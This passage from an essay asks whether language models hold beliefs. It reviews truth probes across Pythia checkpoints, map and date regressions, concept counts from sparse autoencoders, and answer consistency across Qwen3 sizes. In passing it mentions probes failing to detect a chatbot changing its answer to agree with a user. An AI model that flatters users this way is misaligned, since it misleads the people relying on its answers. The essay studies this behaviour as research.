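- *Use*: the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to determine its output.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum for any of them. The better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes a model's weights. We can therefore assess each checkpoint on its own, as a sorites series requires.

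A probe tests accuracy most directly, through its score on unseen statements. But accuracy alone is weak evidence, because on any list of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

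Probes can also test coherence and uniformity if experimenters choose the statements well, though results so far are mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers mostly pick up a direction that reverses when a sentence is negative, while probes on middle layers mostly pick up a direction for truth in general. Dies and colleagues found that the degrees of belief they decoded were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. To test uniformity, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, empirical and fictional truth, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but did little better than chance at detecting when a chatbot had changed its answer to agree with a user.

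To test for use, experimenters shift the activations along the candidate direction and check whether the output changes as it would if the model's belief had changed. When Ying and colleagues did this, directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while the direction common to all kinds made it slightly worse. So the most uniform representation did not do the most to guide the output.

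### Why predicting text would reward tracking truth

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument about bare models confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. The reply applies to language models only if tracking truth helps with prediction.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest how it could. According to their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second.

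The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. Among the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. So one false mention roughly doubles the chance that another mention in the same article is false, from about 2% to about 4%. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as a false mention. The figures therefore show that denied events tend to appear together, which is a weaker result than showing that false statements do.

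The benefit to the model is easiest to calculate in an artificial world where every subject has one correct attribute, just as France has one capital, Paris. Each training text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from A possibilities. Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict the second attribute in a text.

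If it ignores whether the first pair was true, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the alternatives. If it can tell, its loss is zero on true texts and log A on false ones, or (1 − ρ) log A on average. As A grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

measured in bits. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are true and 0.011 bits when 99.9% are. Training therefore rewards tracking truth as long as some texts are false, but only slightly when falsehoods are rare.

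### Memorisation first, separation later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on texts of this kind, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ set to 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true texts. It assigned the correct attribute equally high probability in false texts, although those texts usually contained a different attribute.

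After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a linear probe abruptly became able to separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the probability the model assigned to the correct attribute in false texts fell. Neither the probe's AUC nor this probability depends on a cut-off, so the change is not an artifact of a scoring threshold.

A simplified version of the model shows how the separation works. The network combines a contribution from the subject with one from the attribute:

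- the subject contributes β₁ × (its correct attribute) − α₁ × (the subject itself);
- the attribute contributes α₂ × (the subject it belongs to) − β₂ × (the attribute itself).

All four coefficients are positive. For "France, Paris", the contributions add up to (α₂ − α₁) × France + (β₁ − β₂) × Paris, which is close to zero if the coefficients are similar. For "France, Rome", the sum is −α₁ × France + α₂ × Italy + β₁ × Paris − β₂ × Rome, and no terms cancel. So true texts leave a shorter vector than false ones. The next operation, normalisation, rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction of the second attribute. The model therefore makes a more confident prediction after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the first attribute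 in this simplified model.

In the fully trained model, the separation of true from false took longer to appear when fewer texts were false. It still appeared when 99.9% of texts were true, but not when all of them were. This is what one would expect, since the reward for separating true from false shrinks as false texts become rarer. Small transformers with two, five or nine layers, trained on English sentences about one relation at a time, also memorised first and separated true from false later.

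### Fifteen checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues tested fifteen of Pythia-6.9B's checkpoints to find out whether a model trained on ordinary text develops in the same way. They joined four factual statements into each prompt. The first three were either all true or all false, and the researchers took three measurements at the fourth. Memorisation is the share of cases where the model's most probable next token is correct. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the entropy gap is the entropy after false statements minus the entropy after true ones. The probe AUC measures how well a linear probe distinguishes prompts with true surrounding statements from those with false ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

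| Step | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUC | Change in AUC | Change per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 | – | – |
| 512 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.435 | +0.052 | +0.102 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 | +0.032 | +0.066 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 | +0.120 | +0.060 |
| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 | +0.061 | +0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 | +0.019 | +0.004 |
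| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 | +0.087 | +0.009 |
| 40,000 | 0.727 | 0.329 | 0.759 | +0.005 | 0.000 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 | +0.043 | +0.002 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 | +0.019 | +0.001 |
| 110,000 | 0.849 | 0.485 | 0.835 | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| 120,000 | 0.842 | 0.536 | 0.835 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 | −0.052 | −0.005 |
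| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 | +0.048 | +0.004 |

The rows are between 488 and 20,000 steps apart, so the size of a change between rows is a poor guide to its speed. The AUC rises by 0.448 in total, and 59% of that rise comes in the first 5,000 steps, which make up 3.5% of training. The AUC rises more than eighty times as fast over those steps as it does after step 20,000. On a graph with evenly spaced steps, the curve would climb steeply and then flatten, but with the steps on a logarithmic scale it would look much more like a steady climb.

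No change between neighbouring rows exceeds 0.120, which rules out a single lasting jump from chance to good separation. A smaller jump could have happened between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The entropy gap gives more reason to suspect one, since it widens from 0.005 to 0.219 in that interval and is no wider at step 5,000. The checkpoint at step 2,000 is public, but Ravfogel and colleagues didn't include it.

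### How large is the noise?

The table has no error bars, so we must estimate the noise from irregularities in the numbers. The AUC drops by 0.052 between steps 120,000 and 130,000, then regains 0.048 by the end. The entropy gap is widest at step 130,000, which suggests that the probe did badly there, not that the model lost the signal. The AUC has a standard deviation of 0.02 over the last seven checkpoints, a figure that includes the dip and any real improvement.

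Early in training, the errors may be larger. An untrained network should give an AUC of about 0.5, but the value at step 0 is 0.383, and the AUC is still below 0.5 at step 1,000. A small test set could explain this. With 50 true and 50 false contexts, for example, the standard error at chance level is 0.058, so 0.383 would be two standard errors too low. Near the end of training, the standard error for a test set of that size would be about 0.04, which could also explain the dip. Alternatively, the probe may have been trained on one prompt of a matched pair and tested on the other. An untrained network gives the two prompts similar activations, but their labels are opposite, so the probe would tend to get the second one wrong.

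With noise this large, we can trust the overall rise but not most of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Only three of those changes exceed 0.06. For instance, the slow rise from step 5,000 to step 10,000 and the faster rise after it could be a smooth climb with one low reading at step 10,000.

Probe performance also rose during training in larger tests on other models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) used 36,000 test statements, which reduced the sampling error in AUC to about 0.002. For OLMo-3 7B, another model with public checkpoints, the AUC rose from 0.714 after 10,000 steps to 0.849 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.889 in the released model. These probes classified individual statements, so the rise also occurs without a true or false context in the prompt. But the series begins at step 10,000 and misses the period in which Pythia's AUC rose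 fastest. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered 360 checkpoints of a different 7B model and found that probe accuracy rose early and then fluctuated.

Wu and Wei also warn that AUC can make steady progress look like a plateau because it can't exceed 1, so they measure the remaining error, 1 − AUC. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, this error falls smoothly, by about 14% with each doubling in size. In Pythia-6.9B, it falls by 40% between steps 3,000 and 20,000 and another 31% by the end of training, so the later improvement is larger than it looks in the AUC column.

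### Why the small model jumps and Pythia climbs

Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from when facts appear in training. The small model is trained on the same limited set of facts from the start, while new facts keep appearing in Pythia's training data. If each group of facts has its own abrupt transition, and the transitions happen at different times, their average will change gradually.

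The memorisation column fits this explanation, since the model completes 24% of the statements correctly at step 3,000, 55% at step 10,000 and 88% at the end. Research on how models learn facts fits it too. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that models go through a plateau before they acquire precise facts, and that the plateau is shorter when the training data are unevenly distributed. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) attributes the sudden end of such a plateau to the tokens the model learns last. Facts differ greatly in how often they occur in ordinary text, so their plateaus could well end at different times.

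This explanation is untested. One could group the statements by the checkpoint at which Pythia first completes them correctly, and run the probe on each group separately. If staggered transitions produce the slope, each group should show its own jump. One could also introduce facts gradually into the small model's training and see whether its jump becomes a gradual rise.

The large model's signal may instead climb because the model works differently, regardless of when it learns the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The probe may also combine several cues that become available at different times. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of a 1B model, spaced 1,000 steps apart. Morally loaded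 words became distinguishable at step 1,000, positive and negative sentiment at step 2,000, and moral differences that depend on a combination of words at step 5,000. The distinctions between single words appeared sharply and the others gradually. False statements may likewise become detectable first through unusual word pairings and only later through a mismatch with what the model has stored.

The order of events also differs between the two models. The small model separates true from false long after it has memorised the facts, while in Pythia memorisation and AUC rise together. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models that had already completed their main training, and found that these models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, the reverse of the small model's order. The models may have learned to judge statements during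 their earlier training, so the result doesn't refute the account of the small model, but it does show that a model can judge a fact before fully memorising it.

### What the probe classifies

Pythia's AUC measures how well the activations distinguish a true context from a false one. This is narrower than belief in general, because it doesn't show whether the model takes the last statement, or claims outside the prompt, to be true. Similarly, someone reading a hoax website can notice that it is unreliable without having an opinion on its next claim. Context also affects probes trained on individual statements. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that such a probe's output for a sentence changes with the sentences before it, even when they are irrelevant.

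The table also provides little evidence on three of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. It doesn't test negation, rewording, or whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. The entropy gap shows that Pythia's output depends on whether the context is true, but not that the direction found by the probe is responsible. Ravfogel and colleagues intervened on Llama-3-8B, a more capable model. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones, and shifting the activations along the truth direction tended to raise its probability again. Repeating this intervention at each Pythia checkpoint would show whether the model's use of the direction also develops gradually.

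It is also unclear whether the signal tracks truth or only what is predictable from the training text. In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies a subject. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of all four sizes tested showed no preference for the correct solution.

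This is a stronger objection to calling the signal "truth" than to calling it "belief", since a person raised on a consistent set of falsehoods would believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness given the model's evidence might be a more philosophically appealing standard for its beliefs, but they ask for accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test.

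## Maps, dates and concepts inside models of different sizes

Probes can also look for particular facts, such as where a city lies or when a person died. Researchers have done this across families of models, and their results appear to conflict. Regression recovers latitude and longitude from the activations somewhat more accurately at each step up in model size. But researchers who counted concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications" found almost none in Pythia-160M and nearly all in Pythia-410M, the next size up.

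### Reading a map from the activations

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set out to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They used Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models. They gave each model the names of about 40,000 places around the world, one at a time, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of items with dates: historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines.

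Suppose A is a table with one row of activations per place, and Y is a table of the true latitudes and longitudes. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second is a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the regression can fit individual places. Gurnee and Tegmark then predicted the coordinates of places left out of the fit and scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average location for every place scores 0.

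| What the regression predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location, United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location, New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date, art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

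The fit improves at both steps in all six rows, and nothing in the table resembles a jump. But three sizes are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the steps are unequal, since 13B is a little under twice 7B while 70B is more than five times 13B. For the world map, the fit improves by 0.017 per doubling in size over the first step and 0.006 over the second, slowing as it nears the top of the scale. For the map of New York, it improves by 0.020 per doubling and then 0.050. Many of the New York entries are obscure schools, churches and housing projects, and perhaps only large models learn much about them.

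The Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, also improved with size, but they did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect they did worse because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Whether the map improves with model size depends partly on the score. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark also calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing gives 50%. On the world map the figure is 7.1% for the 7B model, 6.8% for 13B and 7.1% for 70B, so by this measure the largest model does no better than the smallest. R² depends on squared errors, so the largest errors affect it most. The larger models may have made fewer large errors without getting the finer arrangement right more often.

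### Counting concepts in ten Pythia sizes

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions in a model's activation space, so that a few of them can approximate the activations for any input. Their autoencoder had 512 directions and could use only one per input. They trained it on the fully trained Pythia-12B's activations for 26,074 exam questions, on subjects from physics to law. Another language model then labelled each direction based on ten questions that triggered it, with labels such as "Fatty Acid Transport" or "Legal Decision-Making Criteria". Sawmya and colleagues kept the directions whose labels reliably predicted which other questions would trigger them, and treated these as concepts.

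The smaller Pythia models have fewer activations per token, so the dictionary doesn't fit them directly. For each model, Sawmya and colleagues calculated the rotation that brought its activations closest to those of Pythia-12B on the same questions. They then counted the active concepts.

Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in the four models below 200 million parameters. In Pythia-410M about 95% were active, 92.9 percentage points more than in the next smaller model, and the share stayed above 98% in the largest models. Only the business concepts departed much from this pattern. A few were active even in the smallest models, but the share did not stay above 90% until the models exceeded a billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store such concepts.

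They also applied the dictionary to 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%.

### Is the jump in the models or in the instrument?

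Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M differ so much in size that even a real jump between them would not refute a tolerance premise about small steps. A real jump would suggest that a model can acquire much of its representation of the world at once, but the regressions provide no evidence of this. The explanation below, that the jump comes largely from the measuring instrument, is an argument and not an experimental result.

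The dictionary describes how the finished Pythia-12B arranges its activations. A small model might separate physics questions from law questions well but still score close to zero, if no rotation can turn its arrangement into Pythia-12B's. So the count may measure how closely a model resembles Pythia-12B rather than how many concepts it has. Sawmya and colleagues' own checks fit this reading, since resemblance to Pythia-12B increases steeply at about the same model size as the concept count. They compared the angles between activations for different questions in each model with the corresponding angles in Pythia-12B. The correlation was 0.34 for the 14M model, rose sharply from 410M onwards and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8B.

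The limit of one direction per question could make the jump even steeper. Suppose a small model scores 0.9 on chemistry questions for the chemistry direction and 1.0 for a direction that responds to all kinds of exam questions. Only the highest score counts, so the chemistry concept is inactive. If a slightly larger model scores 1.1 for chemistry, the concept becomes active for all those questions at once. Like exact-match scoring of sums, this rule can make a small improvement look sudden.

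The angles between a model's activations don't depend on the dictionary and don't change when the model is rotated, so the sharp rise in their correlation comes from the models themselves, which counts against the argument. Linear CKA, another measure of similarity, was already above 0.90 for the 14M model and rose to about 0.99 at 6.9B. Some part of the models' geometry may therefore change quickly around 410 million parameters, even if the concepts don't first appear at that size.

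The most direct control would be to train a separate dictionary on each model's own activations, label the directions in the same way and compare the numbers of concepts. The jump is an artifact of the method if Pythia-160M's dictionary has directions for physics and law as reliable as those of Pythia-410M, and a real difference between the models if it has only a handful of concepts. Researchers could also train a dictionary on one of the ten PolyPythias runs at 160 million parameters, rotate the other nine into it and count their concepts. These models have the same size and similar abilities, so a low count would show that the method can miss concepts a model has.

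The bursts and the dip during training raise the same doubt. Sawmya and colleagues describe a rotation only for the different model sizes, so a concept could drop out of the count at an earlier checkpoint because its direction had turned. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the directions their probes used kept turning during training. It is hard to believe that Pythia-12B lost almost a third of these concepts after step 20,000 and had them back by step 40,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features. In Pythia-6.9B, where Ravfogel and colleagues followed the truth signal, the share of facts completed correctly rose between those two steps. The count can also be too high, since it included some physics and law concepts as active in the first steps, when the network was still close to random.

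### What static word vectors already contain

Regression onto coordinates has a problem of its own. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, obtained rough maps without using a language model at all. The source was static word vectors, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the vectors for the words in its name, and ran the same regression on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. A further test used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article and can therefore distinguish places that share a name. These are the results for the places and people with an article vector:

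| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Word vectors encode geographic information because people write differently about different regions. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for the names of American universities.

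Nobody would attribute beliefs to a file of word vectors, which can't answer a question or do anything else. An R² of 0.8 is therefore not enough to establish the kind of representation that belief requires. Goldstein and Levinstein took Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a sign that models go beyond statistical association. This inference now needs more support.

An untrained network is therefore too easy a baseline here. A better measure is how far a model exceeds the static vectors. Against the article vectors, the advantage in R² for coordinates is about zero for Pythia-2.8B and 0.11 for Llama-2-7B. A plot of this advantage at every size could stay flat over a range where the ordinary R² is already rising.

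Much of the models' success comes from placing things in the right country. Giving every place the average coordinates of its true country would yield an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than either model. Gurnee and Tegmark had foreseen that a model might represent only which country a place belongs to, and that the regression would supply the map. They therefore left one country at a time out of the fit and predicted the locations of the places in it. For the 7B model, the share of other places put closer to the true location than the place itself rose from 7% to 17%, still far better than guessing. The regression tended to get the country's position relative to other places right and its absolute position wrong. But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, the predictions from every model and every set of vectors were less accurate than using the average location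 for every place.

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a model of the world, and some of the results support one. The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R², but their median error is twice as large. The comparison also favours the article vectors, because a language model must work out which place a name refers to. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a place's country could predict, a new regression could still order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the word vectors could predict as well lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B seems to hold some local geography that simple word associations don't supply.

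### Accurate probes on random networks

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) raises a more general problem. In theory, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a random network if the network is wide enough. The paper demonstrates this with small networks whose input encoded a point's position in a square. At a width of about 100 units, a probe could read the position almost perfectly before the networks were trained.

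The reverse calculation, which predicts the activations from the position, did separate trained from untrained networks. Position accounted for about 20% of the variation in the activations of wide untrained networks, and for over 99% in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The probe could pick out position in the untrained networks even though it was only a small part of their activations.

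The two scores can move in opposite directions as models grow. Within DINOv3, a family of image models, the ordinary R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 between the smallest and largest models tested, while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger model may represent many other things besides the map, so a lower reverse score doesn't necessarily mean the map is worse.

These experiments used simulations and image models, and the point about random networks applies less directly to place names. An object's position in a picture depends fairly smoothly on the pixels, but a country's location does not depend smoothly on its spelling, as Austria and Australia show, so no random network could contain information about where either is. Width might still inflate the larger models' scores, because it gives the regression more activations to use. Barenholtz checked this by reducing the activations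 of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers per place, and R² fell by only 0.01 or 0.02.

### Changing the map and watching the answer

Probes alone can't show whether a model uses its map, so researchers have also intervened on the activations.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network of 25 million parameters that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever seeing a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) read the state of the board from the network's activations, then edited the activations to correspond to a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. Linear probes did poorly at first, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they work if each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". Changing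 only the labels made the probes work on the same network, which is a reason for caution about Pythia-160M's low concept count. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later work found board representations even in networks with a single layer, and stronger ones in deeper networks.

Results from language models are less clear. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a song, a film and a book by fixing the activation of a single neuron, which tracks release dates, at different values. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the activations for city names in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and had it name the country. Pushing the activations away from the true location cut accuracy almost to zero, while pushing them closer raised it by only about 0.2 percentage points. The drop alone is weak evidence,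 since a large push may disrupt much besides location. A more specific test moved Tokyo's activations towards the location of Buenos Aires. A classifier attached to the model's last layer then scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan lower, but not by enough to change its answer.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied object positions described in prompts. They added a direction for a spatial relation to the activations of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added relation every time for "above", "below" and "left", in 62% of cases for "in front" and in 5% for "behind". They scored the answers by matching words, so the intervention may have promoted a word without moving the object in any internal map. An intervention's effect can also depend on context.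 In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), one intervention had opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a long conversation.

Even a clean intervention might not show that a map represents the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a map represents the world only if the match between the two explains the model's success. A model trained only to predict text might instead succeed because its map matches the statistics of words. Those statistics usually agree with the real relations, but "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Williams proposes shifting a model's activations towards the real relations in one condition and towards the word statistics in another, then comparing how much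 each shift improves the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues tested only shifts towards the real locations, and only in a model of one size.

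## Consistency across the sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3

Consistency matters most on dispositional and interpretationist accounts of belief. Someone who believes a thing should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and should not also agree that the thing is false. Suppose a man says the chemist closes at six when a neighbour asks when it shuts, but says eight when she asks how late it stays open. We can't say when he believes it closes or predict when he will set out for it. We would have the same problem if he agreed both that it closes at six and that it doesn't.

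Researchers use the word "consistency" for several different requirements. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that there is no agreed definition and that some definitions contradict each other. The kinds they list include semantic consistency (the same answer to questions with the same meaning), negational consistency (opposite answers to a statement and its denial) and transitive consistency (accepting what follows from a chain of statements). In Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 model families, these kinds of consistency do not all change with size in the same way.

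### Vipers with and without brains

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on models of only about 100 million parameters. They trained the models further to answer questions or judge claims, then checked whether the answers were consistent. The models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time on questions such as which team a player belongs to, but only 25.8% of the time on a second set of facts about people.

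Hase and colleagues also tested logical consequences, such as that a viper has a brain if it is a vertebrate. When the models judged the premise correctly, they also judged the consequence correctly in 85.6% of cases. But a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, and the models followed this reversed rule only 16.5% of the time. The models may therefore have scored well in the forward direction because they knew many of the facts, with little connection between them.

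Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, and that "belief-likeness comes in degrees". The models were also more consistent when they were right. On the first set of questions, they gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 91.8% of the time when the original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong.

### Rewording questions for six sizes of Qwen3

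Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Six of them are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so we can see how this kind of consistency changes with size. They drew questions from four datasets: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

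GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times. Faghih and colleagues discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in their answers came from the wording, not chance.

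Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer to a factual question correct, incorrect or not attempted, and each answer to a mathematical problem correct or incorrect. They then used three measures:

- The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions where the label of the original answer differs from the most common label across the rewordings.
- The *conflict rate* is the share of question sets where the model's answers have at least two different labels.
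- The *reliability gap* is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording, minus the share it gets right in every wording.

Here are the mismatch rates for Qwen3, in per cent. In each cell, the first figure is for direct answers and the second is for answers after step-by-step reasoning. The last column is the unweighted average across the four datasets.

| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
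|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 | 18.0 / 18.1 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 | 17.1 / 10.1 |
| 4B | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 | 13.1 / 9.1 |
| 8B | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 | 11.3 / 8.3 |
| 14B | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 | 9.2 / 8.8 |
| 32B | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 | 9.7 / 8.8 |

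For direct answers, the average falls by about half from the smallest model to the largest, and never changes by more than four points between one size and the next. With reasoning, nearly all the improvement comes between 0.6B and 1.7B, and the larger models are about equally consistent. MATH-500 had fewer than 150 usable questions per model, so differences of two or three points there mean little.

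For direct answers, the conflict rate on GSM8K also falls with model size, from 47.6% at 0.6B to 31.7%, 23.1%, 20.8%, 17.2% and finally 16.5% at 32B. A single faulty rewording can create a conflict, so faulty rewordings may account for some of the remaining 16.5%. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model to approve each rewording, the 32B model's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 4.1% to below 3%, while the 0.6B model's rose slightly. The difference between small and large models therefore doesn't depend on poor rewordings.

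In the largest change between adjacent sizes, the bigger model is less consistent. On SimpleQA, the conflict rate for direct answers rises from 8.2% at 0.6B to 47.2% at 1.7B. This is because the 0.6B model did not attempt 90% of the original questions and got none right, while the 1.7B model attempted more than a third. Someone who says "I don't know" to every wording of a question is perfectly consistent but has no opinion, so their consistency is not evidence of one. When the 0.6B model reasoned first, it attempted most of the questions, and its mismatch rate tripled.

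### Right once and right every time

The reliability gap shows how often a correct answer depends on the wording. These are the figures for TruthfulQA, in per cent:

| Size | Direct: right at least once | Direct: right every time | Gap | Reasoning: right at least once | Reasoning: right every time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 43.1 | 8.5 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 8.9 | 26.4 |
| 1.7B | 37.4 | 7.0 | 30.4 | 65.0 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
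| 4B | 63.0 | 16.9 | 46.1 | 74.7 | 48.3 | 26.4 |
| 8B | 68.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 18.3 |
| 14B | 74.3 | 41.2 | 33.1 | 78.8 | 64.8 | 14.0 |
| 32B | 75.5 | 44.1 | 31.4 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 17.8 |

For direct answers, the gap is widest at 4B and about the same at 1.7B and 32B. The gap alone is a poor measure of progress, because a model that gets every question wrong has no gap. A more informative measure is the share of questions a model gets right every time, out of those it gets right at least once. For direct answers, that share is about 20% at 0.6B and 19% at 1.7B, then 27%, 47%, 55% and 58% at the next four sizes. With reasoning, it is 25% at 0.6B, then 52%, 65%, 77%, 82% and 80% at the next five.

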